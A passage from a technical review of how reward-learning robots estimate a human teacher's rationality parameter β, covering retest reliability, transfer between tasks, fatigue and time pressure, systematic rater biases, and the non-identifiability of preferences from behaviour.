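The players had probably found a shortcut. For every robot that required a key press there was a matching one that didn't, so a player who had worked out either robot could deduce the other. Several players' comments suggested they had done this. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because so few mistakes remained.

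In a second experiment, Zorowitz and colleagues removed the shortcut. They used 24 types of robot instead of 8, showed each one fewer times, and no longer guaranteed that each group contained a matching pair. Sensitivity still rose over the sessions, but by much less.

Practice affects simpler choices too. In Schurr's study, β rose over the weeks for both lotteries and delayed sums, meaning that people became more consistent, although these tasks have no right answers to learn. A curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens fit the effect of practice well, but in some tasks performance kept improving well beyond the first few sessions.

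A researcher who calibrates a teacher in her first session will therefore tend to get a β that is soon too low. With only one teacher, underestimating β is usually safer than overestimating it. The error is more serious when the robot compares teachers, because a teacher calibrated on her second visit could get up to three times the weight of an equally good teacher calibrated on her first. Zorowitz and colleagues recommend a practice session before the first real measurement, which would remove much of this difference.

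### Why the ICC can miss a shift in everyone's β

In Zorowitz's first experiment, the average player's sensitivities to reward and punishment almost tripled between sessions, yet their ICCs were 0.87 and 0.96. The statistical model gave each session its own group average, so the ICC measured only how consistently players differed from that average and did not reflect the rise. A robot that kept the first day's values would later underestimate the average player's sensitivity by a factor of almost three.

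The absolute-agreement ICC does count such shifts, but it can be insensitive to them. In Williams's study, the average sensitivity to wins rose from 2.05 to 2.51, an increase of 22%. If this had been the only change between the sessions, the absolute-agreement ICC would still have been about 0.91, because the differences between people were much larger than the shift. In simulations, Williams and colleagues found little or no correlation between this ICC and the amount of variation due to shifts between sessions.

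Mkrtchian's gambling task shows the same thing with real choices. Average β rose significantly between the two sessions, but the absolute-agreement ICC was still 0.80. Retest studies should therefore report the change in the average alongside the ICC. A robot could then correct for a shift that affects everyone equally, which is much easier than correcting for changes that differ from person to person.

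### Mood and drift

Mood seems to matter less than practice, and its effect is hard to predict. Schurr's participants reported their mood before each session. When they were in a better mood than usual, their β for delayed sums was lower, so their choices were more random. But in a go/no-go task like Zorowitz's, a better mood went with fewer random responses. The researchers found no clear effect of mood on β for lotteries.

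Schaaf and colleagues tested whether mood affected learning rates, but they didn't test whether it affected β. With the slot machines, people under more stress learned faster from losses, while happier people learned more slowly from them. Neither effect appeared in the reversal task. A robot can't correct its estimate of a teacher's β by asking how she feels, because nobody knows which way to adjust it for a new task.

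In Schurr's study, much of the week-to-week variation in most parameters remained unexplained after the researchers had accounted for practice and mood. Their questions about mood covered the whole day, so the researchers could have missed a change in mood during the task.

A teacher's β can also drift within a session, and a retest study may not reveal it. Suppose she starts each session with a β of 4, gets tired halfway through, and continues with a β of 2. If the options always differ by one unit, a researcher who fits a single β to the whole session will get about 2.6. He will get about 2.6 again the following week and conclude that her β is stable. Comparing odd-numbered choices with even-numbered ones won't show the drift either, because half of each set comes from after she got tired. He would have to compare the first half of the session with the second.

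### The dispute over fitting both sessions together

Researchers disagree about whether to fit the two sessions separately or in one joint model. A joint model estimates the β values for both sessions and how strongly they correlate across people. Supporters say this corrects for measurement noise, because noise makes people look less stable than they are. Critics worry that the model uses each session to adjust the estimate for the other, which makes the two estimates agree artificially.

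In Mkrtchian's study, joint fitting raised every figure except the one for lapses:

| Parameter | Separate fits | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wins, slot machines | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity to losses, slot machines | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| β, gambling | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Schaaf and colleagues found no such general improvement. With a more complex model than the one in the tables above, joint fitting changed the ICC of β from 0.47 to 0.43 for the slot machines and from 0.53 to 0.59 for the reversal task. They also fitted the joint model to simulated players who never changed, and got correlations above 0.98. They suspected that joint fitting might inflate reliability somewhat. But the correct correlation for players who never change is 1, so a better test of inflation would use players who change by a known amount.

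*Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* includes a test of this kind. The researchers simulated 500 pairs of sessions, with 38 people making 160 choices in each session, for each of several true correlations between 0.3 and 0.9. Fitting each session separately substantially underestimated the true correlation. Fitting the sessions jointly and then calculating an ICC from each person's two estimates moderately overestimated it. Taking the reliability directly from the joint model's variances produced no obvious bias.

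Both sides have a point, and the answer depends on which number the researcher takes from the joint model. Mkrtchian and colleagues took theirs from inside the model, the method that did best in the simulations. But each simulated person had a fixed probability of giving one of two answers, with no learning and no β, so it is less certain that the method is unbiased for β.

The ICC from separate fits measures how well one actual estimate of β agrees with the next, noise included. A joint model, even an unbiased one, estimates how stable people's β values would look if the researcher could measure them without error. For the gambling task, the joint model's 0.91 suggests that people's β hardly changed over two weeks, but the 0.80 from separate fits is the better guide to how far a robot can rely on a single calibration session. The gap between the two figures shows roughly how much a longer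 session could improve reliability.

### Predicting the next session's choices

Researchers can avoid the dispute by checking whether estimates from the first session predict what people do in the second. Mkrtchian and colleagues used each person's parameters from the first session to calculate the probability of each choice that person made two weeks later. They compared these probabilities with those calculated from other people's parameters and from the group's average parameters.

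In the gambling task, people's own parameters gave their choices an average probability of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted choices better than other people's parameters or the group's average did. In the slot-machine task, the average probability was 42%, compared with 25% for guessing among four machines. People's own parameters again did better than other people's, but not significantly better than the group's average.

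These predictions used all of a person's parameters. Her attitudes to risk and loss may account for much of the advantage in the gambling task, so the result doesn't show that a personal β improves the predictions. A researcher could test that by giving everyone the group's average β, keeping their other parameters the same, and checking whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the robot loses nothing by using the group's β for every teacher.

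## Carrying the estimate from calibration to teaching

After every calibration, the robot takes the β that researchers measured in a task where they knew the reward and uses it in a task where nobody knows the reward. The retest studies don't cover this step because people did the same task both times. A teacher may spend 15 minutes comparing routes across coloured tiles for points, then compare golf swings according to her own taste. The robot will apply the β from the tiles to the swings, as if she were equally consistent in both tasks.

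### Keeping the value or only the order

β can carry over in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense it keeps its value, so a teacher with a β of 3 on the tiles also has a β of 3 on the swings. The softmax formula needs this. In the weak sense only the order carries over, so whoever was most consistent on the tiles is also most consistent on the swings. Most studies report correlations between tasks. A correlation can be perfect even if everyone's β falls by two thirds.

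A researcher can use the order of the teachers' β values to see who is more consistent, but the order isn't enough for weighing one teacher against another. Suppose two teachers have β values of 3 and 1 in calibration, but 2 and 1.5 when they judge golf swings, so the order stays the same. The more consistent teacher picks swing A once, the other picks swing B twice, and the swings differ by one unit. Weighting each pick by the teacher's β favours A by 3 to 2 with the calibration values, but B by 3 to 2 with the true values.

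Keeping the same β also requires a common unit of reward. A point on a coloured tile has no obvious equivalent in golf, so an equal β means little until the researcher decides how to express both rewards on one scale. Psychologists can avoid this problem by using tasks that pay out in the same way.

### The same people in three games

Eckstein and colleagues tested both senses. They had 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three learning games in one visit, and analysed the 247 who passed the performance checks in all three.

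- In the butterfly game, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right flower paid out 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.
- In the box game, one of two boxes paid out a gold coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The boxes swapped roles several times without warning.
- In the picture game, players learned which of three keys went with each picture, in sets of two to five pictures. The right key always paid out.

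The butterfly and box games both counted a win as 1 and a miss as 0, so they had the same unit. The average temperature (1/β) was 0.095 for the butterflies and 0.33 for the boxes, or β values of about 10.5 and 3. If one option is better by 0.3, a player picks it 96% of the time with the higher β and 71% of the time with the lower one. A researcher who calibrated these people on butterflies and applied the result to boxes would overestimate β by a factor of about 3.5, even though they played both games on the same day.

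The two averages were 0.235 apart, while the standard deviation across people was only 0.009 for the butterflies and 0.15 for the boxes. Knowing which game someone was playing would therefore help more in guessing her β than knowing who she was. Eckstein and colleagues likewise found that estimates of learning rates and forgetting varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task. The statistical models for the butterfly and box games pulled individual estimates towards the group's average, so people probably differ more than the standard deviations suggest.

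Part of the gap may come from the models. The best model for the butterfly game ignored misses, so even the worse flower's value rose whenever it happened to give a reward. This brings the two values closer together, so it takes a higher β to explain the same choices. Using one model throughout would not have solved the problem, because any single model would have been too simple for one game or too complex for another. Reward inference has the same difficulty when a robot's model uses one set of options for calibration and another for teaching.

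People may also have had good reason to behave differently. The boxes swapped without warning, so it made sense to check the other box now and then, but the softmax rule treats each of these checks as noise.

People's ranking by noise carried over between games somewhat better than the noise values did. The table shows how well a person's noise in one game predicted her noise in another, after adjusting for age. A coefficient of 0.28 means that someone one standard deviation noisier than her peers in one game was, on average, 0.28 standard deviations noisier in the other.

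| Games compared | Noise | Learning rate from wins |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and boxes | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Butterflies and pictures | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Boxes and pictures | 0.04 | −0.07 |

Noise in the picture game was modeled as a rate of random choices instead of 1/β, so those estimates can be compared with the others only by rank. Noise carried over between the butterfly game and each of the other games, but not between the box and picture games, which have the least in common. The learning rate from wins carried over about as well as noise did, while the learning rate from losses did not carry over at all.

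Imprecise estimates could have hidden a stronger relationship. To test this, the researchers simulated players who kept the same parameters in all three games, and fitted their choices in the same way. Every parameter of the simulated players carried over from game to game. For noise, the real players' correlations were significantly lower than the simulated ones in two of the three pairs of games. The difference was not significant for butterflies and pictures, but the coefficient there was only 0.19, so the comparison may just have been imprecise.

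A further analysis suggests that β doesn't measure exactly the same thing in each game. When the researchers used all of people's parameters from the box game to predict their noise in the butterfly game, the tendency to repeat a choice was at least as good a predictor (−0.19) as noise (0.14). A person's consistency in one game can therefore show up as a habit of repeating choices in another.

### Five tasks and a second visit

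*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* describes a larger test, with 548 adults and a wider range of tasks. Participants chose among four doors whose chances of winning and losing drifted, and between slot machines with fixed or variable payouts. They also decided whether points were worth some mental effort, chose between sure amounts and gambles, and judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Two weeks later, 115 of them repeated all the tasks.

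Most of the measurements were sound. Recovery was excellent for most parameters, although the correlation was only 0.46 for sensitivity to reward in the dots task. Average retest reliability was 0.43 with separate estimates for each person and 0.64 with a joint model. The dots task was again the exception, with zero reliability for three of its four parameters.

Transfer between tasks was much weaker. The strongest correlation between two β-like parameters was −0.23, for the doors and the slot machines. Because it was negative, the researchers reversed the direction of one parameter, then estimated both tasks in a joint model and got a correlation of 0.35 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.43). They treat this as an upper bound, because they had picked the strongest pair and the joint model allows for measurement noise.

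Even so, β-like parameters were the only group of supposedly similar parameters that showed any relationship between tasks. The test was weak for learning rates, because only two tasks had them and one was the unreliable dots task.

The researchers also compared two ways of grouping all the parameters. One grouped similar parameters, with most of the β-like ones together, and the other grouped parameters from the same task. Grouping by task fitted the second visit's data better, although neither grouping fitted well. The task mattered more than one would hope, as it did in the butterfly and box games.

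### What a calibration is worth at these correlations

We can work out how much a personal calibration tells the robot if the correlation between tasks is r. Let M₁ and S₁ be the average and standard deviation of β across people in the calibration task, and M₂ and S₂ the same figures for the teaching task. The best straight-line guess for a teacher's β when she teaches is

M₂ + r × (S₂/S₁) × (her calibrated β − M₁)

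Suppose β averages 3 in calibration and 2 in teaching, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and r is 0.35. A teacher whose β is 5 in calibration should have a β of about 2.7 when she teaches. A robot that used 5 as her β in teaching would overestimate it by almost a factor of two.

Most of that correction comes from knowing the average for the teaching task. Without personal calibration, the robot's estimate would be 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Personal calibration moves the estimate to 2.7 but lowers the standard deviation only to 0.94. With a correlation of 0.23, the standard deviation would be 0.97, and even with a correlation of 0.5 it would be 0.87. So if researchers can measure only one, they should measure a group's average β in something close to the teaching task rather than a personal β in a different task.

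### Evidence for a shared trait

Some studies have found stronger transfer. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed three learning tasks that 93 people aged 12 to 42 had completed. In the first, players learned whether to press a button or hold back. The second was a reversal task. In the third, an initial choice led to one of two further choices.

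For the first task, the model had separate sensitivities to good and bad outcomes, which serve the same function as β. Sensitivity to good outcomes correlated at 0.47 with its counterpart in the reversal task, and at 0.43 and 0.52 with the two β values in the third task. The learning rates from the three tasks were essentially unrelated, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.01.

These figures are higher than the earlier ones, but the sample was small. The 95% interval around 0.47 runs from about 0.29 to 0.62, so the true correlation could be close to the 0.35 from the larger study. The correlations also don't adjust for age, but age probably explains little of them, since its correlation with sensitivity to good outcomes was only 0.24.

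The result also doesn't extend to bad outcomes. People who were more sensitive to good outcomes in the first task were, if anything, less sensitive to bad ones in the reversal task (−0.30). A teacher who reliably recognises a good golf swing may not be as reliable at telling a bad swing from a worse one.

The choice of model can hide a shared trait. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave 236 people three slot-machine tasks and retested 175 of them six weeks later. In the usual models for these tasks, the weight on differences in value (the equivalent of β) barely correlated between tasks, and one of the correlations was −0.17.

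Two features of the models were partly responsible. In one task, the weight traded off against another parameter that had almost the same effect, and the two correlated at −0.79 in a recovery test. In another, the weight was the difference between two conditions, and such differences are known to be unreliable. When the researchers dropped the redundant parameter and used one condition instead of the difference, the correlations rose enough to show a common factor. This factor accounted for between 29% and 48% of the variation in each task's estimate, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.78 over the six weeks.

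That is good evidence that some people are generally more consistent than others. But measuring this consistency took three tasks, and the evidence concerns only how people rank relative to each other. Over the same six weeks, the average weight on value rose by 20% to 40% in every task. The common factor also correlated at 0.37 with working memory, so it may partly reflect how well people keep track of what each machine has paid. If so, a calibration task that shows all the relevant numbers on screen could miss differences that matter when a teacher has to remember a long video clip.

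None of these studies involved teaching a robot, and most of their tasks required people to learn the values. Two sets of comparisons under rewards the teacher already knows would have more in common than the slot machine and butterfly tasks do. The estimate may well transfer better between them, but these correlations don't guarantee it.

### Noise, hurry and time on task

β can change even when the person and the task stay the same. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, 70 people repeatedly chose between two shapes, each of which came with an amount to win and an amount to lose. Both amounts ranged up to £1. They varied around an average, with a standard deviation of 5p in some blocks of the task and 35p in others. After every choice, the screen showed what each shape had been worth.

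Estimated β was lower when either the wins or the losses were noisier. It did not depend on whether their averages shifted during a block. The unit was the same throughout, so a change of scale can't explain the drop.

Noisier amounts make it harder to tell which shape is better. People may also judge a difference against the spread they are used to, so that 20p seems larger in a block where amounts vary little than in one where they vary a lot. Both explanations suggest that a calibration task with clearly drawn options will give a β that is too high for messier material. For a robot, overestimating β is usually more harmful than underestimating it.

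Time pressure also changes β, among other things. Wu, Schulz and colleagues had 99 people choose among four options, with either no time limit or 400 milliseconds per choice (*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 2022). Under the limit, people earned less and their choices depended less on reward. The researchers traced the faster choices to a lower threshold for deciding. In the simple model of evidence accumulation described earlier, β is proportional to this threshold.

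But the hurried participants' choices became less varied, and the odds that they would repeat their last choice rose by 40%. They also became more wary of uncertain options. If a researcher fitted only β to these choices, the estimate would mix lower sensitivity to reward with a stronger habit of repeating choices, and it would depend on how often the repeated choice happened to be the best one.

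*Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* reports similar shifts in choices between safe and risky options. Time pressure pushed people towards the safe option. As the session went on, they increasingly chose the option they had already chosen most often. Lowering β for a tired or hurried teacher would therefore correct only part of the change in her behaviour.

Measuring the decision process better might not solve the transfer problem. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* covers tasks in which distracting information can suggest the wrong answer. The quality of the evidence people accumulated (roughly the drift rate in the simple model) correlated at only 0.18 between tasks.

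### From comparisons to demonstrations

Moving from one feedback type to another is a bigger change than any of these. The seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues comes closest to measuring its effect on β directly, since they fitted β separately to each person's comparisons and demonstrations. However, they reported how well the robot did with the fitted values, not the values themselves, so we can't tell how much β differed between the two feedback types.

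A ratio from that study would be of limited use anyway, because the researchers deliberately rushed people through the demonstrations but not the comparisons. The gap might have been much smaller with a slower game. A robot that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons needs a separate calibration for each, done with the controls the teacher will use.

### Making calibration resemble teaching

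A good calibration task for the golf arm would use the same arm, video clips, buttons and pace as the teaching task, but a different reward. The researcher might ask the teacher to compare pairs of swings only by how close the ball ends up to the hole. The screen shouldn't display that distance in centimetres, because she will have to judge it by eye when she teaches.

The pairs should also be about as hard as the ones the robot will ask about later, because lapses lower the fitted β more on easy pairs than on hard ones. A robot that chooses its own questions may move towards closer pairs as it learns, so randomly chosen calibration pairs could be too easy. The calibration and teaching sessions should be similar in length, so that calibration captures any fatigue. If the researcher pays for correct answers only during calibration, the teacher may be less careful during teaching.

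One difference will remain, because in teaching the reward is the teacher's own. She may find her own taste easier to apply than somebody else's rule, or she may have only a vague idea of what she wants, and calibration can't show which.

Researchers can test part of the transfer before teaching begins. Ghosal and colleagues held out one reward function at a time, and researchers could hold out a task in the same way. They would fit β on the coloured tiles, then ask the teacher to compare golf swings under a stated reward and check how well the fitted β predicts the answers. Testing a group of teachers this way would also supply the averages and the correlation that the formula above requires.

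### Known-answer items

A researcher can also check β during teaching by mixing in questions whose answers she already knows. For example, the robot could tell the teacher to consider only the distance to the hole for the next few questions, and then return to asking what the teacher prefers.

A few dozen items would be enough to detect a large change in β. Suppose the researcher sets the difficulty so that the teacher will pick the better swing 92% of the time if her calibrated β still holds. If her β has halved, she will pick it only 77% of the time. Out of 40 items, she would get about 31 right instead of 37. The evidence would typically favour the correct value by 20 to 1 after 30 to 40 items, which would take two to three minutes at four seconds each.

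Items with an obvious answer help estimate how often the teacher lapses. The robot might show one swing that sinks the ball and another that misses it, without stating any reward. Nearly all her mistakes on such pairs would be lapses. Two mistakes in 40 would suggest that she presses at random about 10% of the time, since half of her random presses would be right by luck. The researcher can learn almost nothing from these items about β on harder pairs, and must also be right about what the teacher wants. If she cares only about a graceful swing, she may prefer the miss.

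Repeating some of the real questions avoids that assumption. If the teacher picks the better swing with probability p each time, her two answers to the same question will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For a pair on which p is 92%, her expected agreement with herself is 85%. If her β halves, p falls to 77% and agreement to 65%. The researcher can look for a fall in β without knowing the reward by comparing how often she agrees with herself early and late in the session. The repeats should be spaced well apart, with left and right swapped, so she is less likely to remember her first answer. Agreement could also fall because her preferences are changing, and a mistake she makes consistently will count as agreement.

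If the stated-reward items show that β has changed, they can also give a new estimate of it. Forty items at the best difficulty give a standard error of about 24%, which is imprecise but small compared with the 3.5-fold difference in β between the butterfly and box games.

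## When the teacher's mistakes are systematic

If the camera filming the golf arm stands behind the tee, a ball that rolls past the hole looks closer to the hole than one that stops equally far short, because perspective shrinks distances further from the camera. A teacher who wants the ball near the hole will therefore overrate swings that go too far. The softmax rule can't represent this bias, because it makes the better option more likely to be chosen when β is above 0 and both options equally likely when β is 0.

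Suppose swing A stops short, swing B rolls past, and A is better by one unit, but the teacher picks B 75% of the time. If the researcher knows the reward, the best-fitting β is −1.1, which gives A a probability of 25%. If β can't be negative, the best fit is 0. The robot then ignores everything she says, including her answers about pairs of swings that both stop short, which she may judge well. Allowing the negative value doesn't help, because the robot would then treat her choices in those pairs as evidence for the swing she rejected.

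A real calibration session would probably hide the problem. If a fifth of the pairs are like A and B, and the rest have the same difference in reward but she gets them right 90% of the time, separate fits would give a β of 2.2 for the ordinary pairs and −1.1 for those like A and B. A single fit to all her answers would give 1.2, which looks unremarkable but is too low for most of her answers and has the wrong sign for the rest.

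When the robot doesn't know the reward, it learns the wrong preference. The table shows the odds it gives to "B is better by 1" over "A is better by 1" if it starts with even odds and the teacher keeps picking B three times out of four.

| Answers about A and B | Assumed β of 1 | Assumed β of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 148 to 1 |

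More answers would correct random errors, but here they make the robot surer of a mistake. A low β only delays this.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same danger in human ratings of language models' answers. Neural networks can often learn well despite a lot of random mislabelling, but a reward model is likely to learn a bias that many raters share. If such a bias raises B's share of the choices from 50% to 75%, B's inferred advantage rises by 1.1 under the softmax formula with a β of 1.

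### What a fitted β can do for a biased teacher

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested how far fitting β helps when the teacher is biased. They simulated three kinds of teacher on their grid of coloured tiles. Short-sighted teachers discounted later rewards too heavily. Extreme-focused teachers cared more about a route's most rewarding moment than its total reward. Optimistic teachers overestimated the chance of a good outcome when a move could have several results. All three followed the softmax rule with a β of 1, but applied it to miscalculated values.

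When learning from demonstrations, a robot with a fitted β did better than one with the default of 1 if the teacher was short-sighted or extreme-focused. Fitting made no difference with optimistic teachers. A third robot, given the teacher's exact bias, often did much better than either.

Calibration carried over for a short-sighted teacher because her fitted β stayed about the same from one reward function to another. An optimistic teacher's fitted β varied more, and when her optimism was extreme, the softmax rule could not fit her behaviour well under any reward function.

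A good fit did not guarantee success either. For very short-sighted teachers, the fitted β was stable and the softmax rule matched their behaviour closely. The robot still did worse than the robot that knew the bias, because every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well. Checking only the fit would not have revealed this problem.

*Human irrationality* reports that a robot applying the softmax rule to simulated people with systematic biases could end up with worse beliefs about the reward than if it had ignored the people and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a larger one further off. The robot concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

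Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. *Human irrationality* fixed the robot's β at 10 and scored the robot by the probability it gave to the true reward, which severely penalizes overconfidence. Ghosal et al. fitted β and measured how well the robot then behaved. Fitting β can limit the damage from a bias by making the robot less confident, but it doesn't show which way to correct for it.

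A robot that knows a person's bias can learn more from that person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* includes a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned well ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching her. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. A robot that knew she was short-sighted gained about one bit from watching her, enough to halve the number of possible reward functions.

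### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the bias

The robot has to identify a bias before it can correct for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

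The golf teacher who picks B might want the ball near the hole and misjudge distance. She might like long putts and judge them perfectly. Or she might hate long putts and reliably choose what she hates. Watching her for longer won't help, because all three explanations remain possible even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a three-step argument against having the robot prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

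1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, and this takes only one short extra instruction. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that description. One says that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another says that she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and is perfectly rational.
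3. A sensible explanation has to say more. It must specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the explanation has to include both figures.

The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which they support with examples, but they also have a simpler argument that doesn't depend on it. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, so that a person who maximises one thing becomes a person who minimises its opposite, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. The robot therefore can't use simplicity to work out even whether she likes long putts or hates them.

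This reversal is much worse than the confusion between β and the reward scale, which leaves the ranking of the swings intact. In the softmax rule, it is the sign flip of β and the reward described earlier. Researchers rule it out whenever they require β to be positive, usually without mentioning it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a requirement a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

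Their result is no reason to give up on reward inference, since nobody relies on simplicity alone. But it means a researcher who wants to correct for bias has to state her assumptions.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turn rewards into routes across a grid, then used it to infer the rewards behind new routes. One version learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, so it was a calibration task that fit an entire planner instead of β. Another version had no known rewards, but started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it.

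They tested 12 simulated demonstrators: one optimal, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. The table shows how much of the maximum reward the robot obtained on average by acting on the reward it had inferred.

| How the robot modelled the demonstrator | Percentage of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0 |
| Softmax rule | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 |
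| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 |
| Planner learned with neither | 2.6 |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The robot in that row was the best at predicting behaviour, but it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. In new grids it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the two successful learned planners.

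Shah and colleagues were nevertheless discouraged, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum, while the planner learned from known rewards obtained only 86.9%. This comparison seems too pessimistic, because the exact planner did badly with most of the noisy demonstrators and averaged 71.9% over all 12. The 7,000 grids are a more serious obstacle, since no human teacher could supply that much calibration data. The method also assumes that people plan in the same way across tasks, but the researchers think people probably have different biases in different tasks.

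Assuming a particular kind of bias requires far less data. In *Human irrationality*, this helped even when the assumption was slightly wrong. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, but the robot assumed they discounted the future too steeply. It still inferred their rewards better than a robot that used the softmax rule.

A researcher can also change what the person experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who learns which slot machines pay best. An observer sees her choices but not the payouts. If the user mistakes half of her losses for wins, a machine that pays 20% of the time seems to her to pay 60%. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose machine really pays 60%, so the observer can't tell the two apart by watching.

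Confirmation bias is different, because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the surer she is that a machine is good, the more of its losses she disregards. The observer can detect this bias by forcing a run of losses on a machine she trusts, because an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one keeps playing. They proved that if she is confident enough at the start, a finite run of losses distinguishes the two with as small a chance of error as the observer likes. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on belief. For example, a user who overlooks some of her wins but recognises every loss reacts to the forced losses just as an unbiased user would.

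A calibration task avoids the first difficulty, because the researcher knows what each option is worth. She can see that the machine pays 20% and that the user treats it as if it paid 60%.

### Lowering β for suspect answers

Horter and colleagues propose a way to correct for bias without modelling each bias. An AI judge reads a question, two possible answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. Each comparison then gets its own β:

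β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

For their larger dataset, they set k to 30 and θ to 0.4. β is then 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5, so it is close to 1 or 0 unless D is near θ.

The researchers used one set of 205 questions covering eight biases and another of about 29,000 covering 29. Every question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, such as that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated the human labels, with three for the tempting answer to every one for the right answer, so the teacher was wrong 75% of the time.

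On the larger dataset, a language model trained with the varying β gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Models trained with a fixed β fell to about 1.7%. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all failed, as expected, because the wrong answer gets the higher reward for any positive β. On the smaller dataset, the varying β gave 49% against about 10%, but the test had only 21 questions.

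Under the softmax formula, the method can reverse a majority of wrong labels. If the one correct label has a β of 0.95 and the three wrong ones have a β of 0.05 each, the best-fitting reward is 2.5 higher for the right answer than for the wrong one.

This β probably no longer measures anything about a person. A probability model must use the same β for both possible answers to a question, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Here β depends on which answer the person gave. If the right answer is better by one unit, these β values give it a probability of 0.72 and the wrong answer 0.49, for a total of 1.21.

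The β in this method is closer to a weight on data than to a measurement of the teacher. When the reward model is undecided between two answers, halving β has the same effect on the next training step as counting the label half as much. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explicitly reweights training data, using weights that clearly don't measure the people who labelled it. It starts from a desired change in a reward model, such as better performance on test items where superficial features mislead, and calculates how much each training pair should count.

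One of Horter's own experiments supports this. In it, β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. This β is closer to a rationality parameter, because it describes how reliable people are in a given situation. But accuracy on the smaller dataset was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β, so the improvement came entirely from looking at which answer the person had chosen.

The judge therefore supplies the normative assumption. In the main experiment, the labels for every question favoured the wrong answer by three to one, so only the judge could have pointed the reward model towards the right one. The results by type of bias support this. On the larger dataset, the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy all improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed β, while the four on which its accuracy was close to chance improved by at most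 one point. The judge also needed some known answers: 20 annotated examples of each bias, which showed where its scores pointed the wrong way, and a validation set for choosing k and θ.

Horter and her co-authors acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. They reply that they allow this only where psychologists have found that people choose less rationally. This is a fair defence for questions about probability, which have right answers, but it wouldn't protect a golf teacher who likes graceful swings from a judge that considers grace a distraction.

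### Checks that expose a bad fit

Researchers can look for bias in the calibration data before they trust a fitted β. Accuracy that doesn't rise with the difference in reward is one warning, although lapses or a habit of repeating choices could also cause it. Accuracy below 50% is a clearer sign, because the softmax rule can't explain it at any difference in reward. If the golf teacher gets only 5 of 20 pairs like A and B right, chance is a poor explanation, since random guessing would produce a score that low only about 2% of the time.

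A biased teacher's accuracy can look normal if the researcher combines pairs in which the bias hurts with pairs in which it helps. The golf teacher has a β of 2.2 on ordinary pairs. To make her pick B 75% of the time, the camera must add 3.3 to her log-odds of choosing the ball that rolls past the hole. When the ball that rolls past is better by one unit, she picks it more than 99% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, she is right 62% of the time, the same as an unbiased teacher with a β of 0.5.

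Her mistakes reveal the bias. In 40 such pairs she would make about 15, and practically all would favour the ball that rolled past, whereas random errors would split about evenly. The researcher can then add the bias to the model:

log-odds of A = β(rA − rB) + b(sA − sB)

where s is 1 for a ball that rolls past the hole and 0 for one that doesn't. Given enough answers, this recovers a β of 2.2 and a b of 3.3. It works only because the researcher knows the reward. In teaching, b would look exactly like a taste for long putts, so the robot has to bring the value of b from calibration and assume that it still holds. The researcher also has to think of the right feature to test.

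The last check, suggested by Pitis, is whether the log-odds between two options change when others become available. Under the softmax rule they shouldn't, even if the new option nearly duplicates an old one, as the second left-hand route around the rug does.

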